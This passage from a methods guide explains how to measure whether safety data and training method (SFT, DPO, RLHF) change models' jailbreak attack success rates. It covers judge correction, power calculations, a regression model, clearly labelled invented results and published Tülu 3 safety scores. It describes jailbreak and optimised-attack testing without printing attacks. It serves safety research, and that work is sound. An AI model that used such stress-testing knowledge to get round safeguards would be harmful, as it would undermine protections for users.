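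The team then tests every model on plain harmful requests, the same requests inside fixed jailbreaks, optimised attacks with the same number of steps and restarts for each model, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from a source that the training data did not use. Sampling several responses per prompt is worth the extra compute because it lets the test detect smaller differences. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a test of 198 questions with one answer each can reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more between two models. With ten answers each, that falls to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance.

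Most of this is practical at one billion parameters. Chang and colleagues used about 1.9 hours of H200 GPU time per model to generate and judge 20 responses to each of 6,226 prompts. Doing the same for 36 models would take about 67 GPU hours, excluding any optimised attacks.

For the judge audit, people label a blind sample of responses from each method. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to estimate the judge's hit rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $a$ from such labels. The corrected value of a flagged share $f$ is $(f-a)/(s-a)$, which requires separate values of $s$ and $a$ for each method.

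When the judge misses few harmful responses, a simpler correction is to multiply the share of responses it flags by its precision, the proportion of flags that people confirm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends correcting ASR for precision. If the judge flags 40% of responses from both an SFT and a DPO model, but people confirm 60% of the flags for SFT and 80% for DPO, the corrected ASRs are 24% and 32%. In one audit by Chang and colleagues, precision ranged from 53% to 91% across 15 models, although some of that range must be chance because each model had only about 80 labels.

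### How small an effect the design can detect

The quantity of most interest is the interaction between method and data. In the notation of the earlier four-cell example, it is:

$$I=\big[Y(\text{DPO},S)-Y(\text{SFT},S)\big]-\big[Y(\text{DPO},0)-Y(\text{SFT},0)\big]$$

A negative value means that the safety data lowered ASR more under DPO than under SFT.

If every cell average has an independent standard error $e$, the difference between two cells has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,e$, and the interaction, which combines four cells, has one of $2e$. Chang and colleagues put $e$ at 1.99 points for an average over three base models with one seed each, which gives standard errors of about 2.8 points for the difference and 4.0 for the interaction. An estimate must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 8 points for the interaction. The design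 would detect a true interaction of 8 points only about half the time, and would usually miss smaller ones. By Miller's power formula, an interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points, for the design to detect it 80% of the time.

This is pessimistic for cells that share a base model. In the data from Chang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 between post-training seeds. If a base model shifts ASR by the same amount in every cell, subtracting one cell from another cancels that shift and leaves only the variation between seeds.

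| Planning assumption | Standard error per cell | Difference between two cells | Interaction | Smallest significant interaction | Interaction detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cells, three base models each | 1.99 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Shared base model, three seeds, spread of 2.1 points | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Shared base model, three seeds, spread of 3 points | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

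The last row is included because a spread of 2.1 points may be too optimistic. In the three DPO runs by Chang and colleagues that differed only in example order, refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 3 points on each of two sets of jailbreaks. Three runs give only a very rough estimate, so the team should measure the spread in a pilot. Detecting a 5-point interaction 80% of the time would take six seeds per cell if the spread is 2.1 points and twelve if it is 3. Extra test prompts can't replace those seeds, because they make measurements of the existing models more precise but don't show how much results vary between training runs.

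Using a single base model also limits how far the result generalises. With nearly the same compute, the team could take three pretraining runs on the same data, give each its own SFT start, and train one seed per cell from each start. The comparisons would still be paired, and the team would learn whether the pattern holds on more than one base model.

### The regression and three ways it could come out

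A regression can use the result for each response instead of just the cell averages:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_m+\gamma_d+\delta_{md}+u_{\text{run}}+v_{\text{request}}+w_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a harmful response, $m$ is the method and $d$ is the safety share. SFT at 0% is the baseline, with log-odds $\alpha$. The term $\beta_{\text{DPO}}$ is the effect of using DPO instead of SFT without safety data, $\gamma_{10\%}$ is the effect of the 10% share under SFT, and $\delta_{\text{DPO},10\%}$ is the interaction between the two. The last three terms are random effects, included because some runs, requests and jailbreaks produce more harmful responses than others.

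*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends a linear model with random effects for the prompts, and a logistic version like this one as a check when outcomes are yes or no. The prompt terms improve precision. In a comparison of six models, adding a term for each question cut the standard error of a difference from 1.57 to 1.30 points. This design must add a term for the training run, because the analysis would otherwise treat thousands of responses from three runs as thousands of independent tests of the method.

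Twelve cells allow 66 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19% of the time, even with only six pairs. The team should name a few comparisons in advance, such as the DPO and RLHF interactions at 10%, and correct for their number. If the team compares every pair, the Python library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to all of them.

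An interaction can look different in log-odds than in percentage points. A fall in ASR from 60% to 43% is about equal in log-odds to a fall from 10% to 5%, but the first is 17 percentage points and the second is 5. The team should convert the fitted values back into ASRs and report the interaction in percentage points as well.

The ASRs in this table are invented, and each cell shows the change from the 0% to the 10% safety share.

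| Outcome | SFT | DPO | RLHF | Interaction, DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dominate | 62% → 22% | 60% → 21% | 63% → 20% | +1 point |
| Method dominates | 62% → 55% | 40% → 34% | 38% → 31% | +1 point |
| Method matters only with safety data | 61% → 40% | 62% → 18% | 60% → 20% | −23 points |

If data dominate, $\gamma_{10\%}$ is large and the method terms are close to zero. The team can report that safety data lowered ASR by about 40 points regardless of method. It can't report that the methods are equal, because the design can't detect a difference of a few points.

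If the training method explains most of the difference, DPO and RLHF will lower ASR by about 20 points even with no harmful requests in their data. That would be surprising for preference pairs about cooking and code. Before crediting the training objective, the team should check the data again for unlabelled safety rows and test whether the models have started to refuse harmless requests or write nonsense.

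In the last row, the methods perform equally without safety data and differ by more than 20 points with it. DPO learned more from the safety pairs than SFT did from the preferred responses alone. DPO's lead could come from the rejected responses rather than its loss, and RLHF's lead could come from its on-policy data. The 1% and 3% cells would show how much safety data it takes for the methods to differ.

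A study with only the usual two checkpoints, SFT without safety data and DPO with it, would find a gap of 41 points in the first row and 43 in the last. These gaps are almost identical, but a developer who can use only SFT should expect an ASR of 22% in one case and 40% in the other.

### Designs for smaller budgets

Many teams already have those two checkpoints. If both started from the same model and trained on the same number of examples, a team can complete a four-cell design with two more runs, one using SFT with the safety data and one using DPO with ordinary pairs in place of the safety pairs. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2.1 to 3 points, one seed per cell gives the interaction a standard error of 4.2 to 6 points, so only interactions beyond about 8 to 12 points would be distinguishable from seed noise. The team has to take that standard deviation from other work because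 it can't be estimated from single runs. With the invented figures from the last row, the team could report: "On this base model, with 10% safety data, one DPO run had an ASR 22 points lower than one SFT run trained on the same prompts and preferred responses."

People who can't train models can compare public checkpoints, preferably consecutive stages of one recipe with published data. Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and report these safety averages, where higher is safer:

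| Tülu 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The safety score fell at all three sizes, but the DPO stage also brought new data, as with OLMo 3, so the fall can't be attributed to DPO alone. Finding the same fall in three models makes it more likely that this recipe causes it, but doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible. A report could therefore say, "Tülu 3's safety average fell by 2.2 to 5.9 points during the DPO stage, which changed both the objective and the data."

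### What to report

Chang and colleagues published their predictions beside the results, including the ones that failed, such as a predicted judge accuracy of at least 90% that came out at 88%. That is a good habit to copy, because readers can then see which comparisons the team chose before it knew the answers. A full report of the experiment should include:

- whether the question is about a recipe effect or an objective effect, and which comparisons the team planned in advance
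- the base model, the starting checkpoint and the safety data in each, marked "unknown" where nobody has published them
- the number of safety rows in each cell, their share of rows and of tokens, and the number of passes over them
- who or what wrote the preferred and rejected responses, and which methods used the rejected ones
- the number of tuning runs per method, the rule for choosing settings, and the training budget in examples, tokens and updates
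- the result of every seed
- ASR on plain requests, fixed jailbreaks and optimised attacks, with the effort spent on each attack
- over-refusal on harmless look-alikes
- the judge's error rates for each method, with ASRs before and after correction
- the ASR in all cells and the interaction in percentage points, with 95% intervals

If the last row of invented results were real, the experiment would support this claim: "Starting from one SFT checkpoint, DPO on 20,000 preference pairs, 10% of them with harmful requests, gave an ASR of 18% under fixed jailbreaks, compared with 40% for SFT on the same prompts and preferred responses. Without harmful requests, the rates were 62% for DPO and 61% for SFT. We tested one base model, with three seeds per cell." It would not support the broader claim an abstract might make, that "preference training makes language models robust to jailbreaks."
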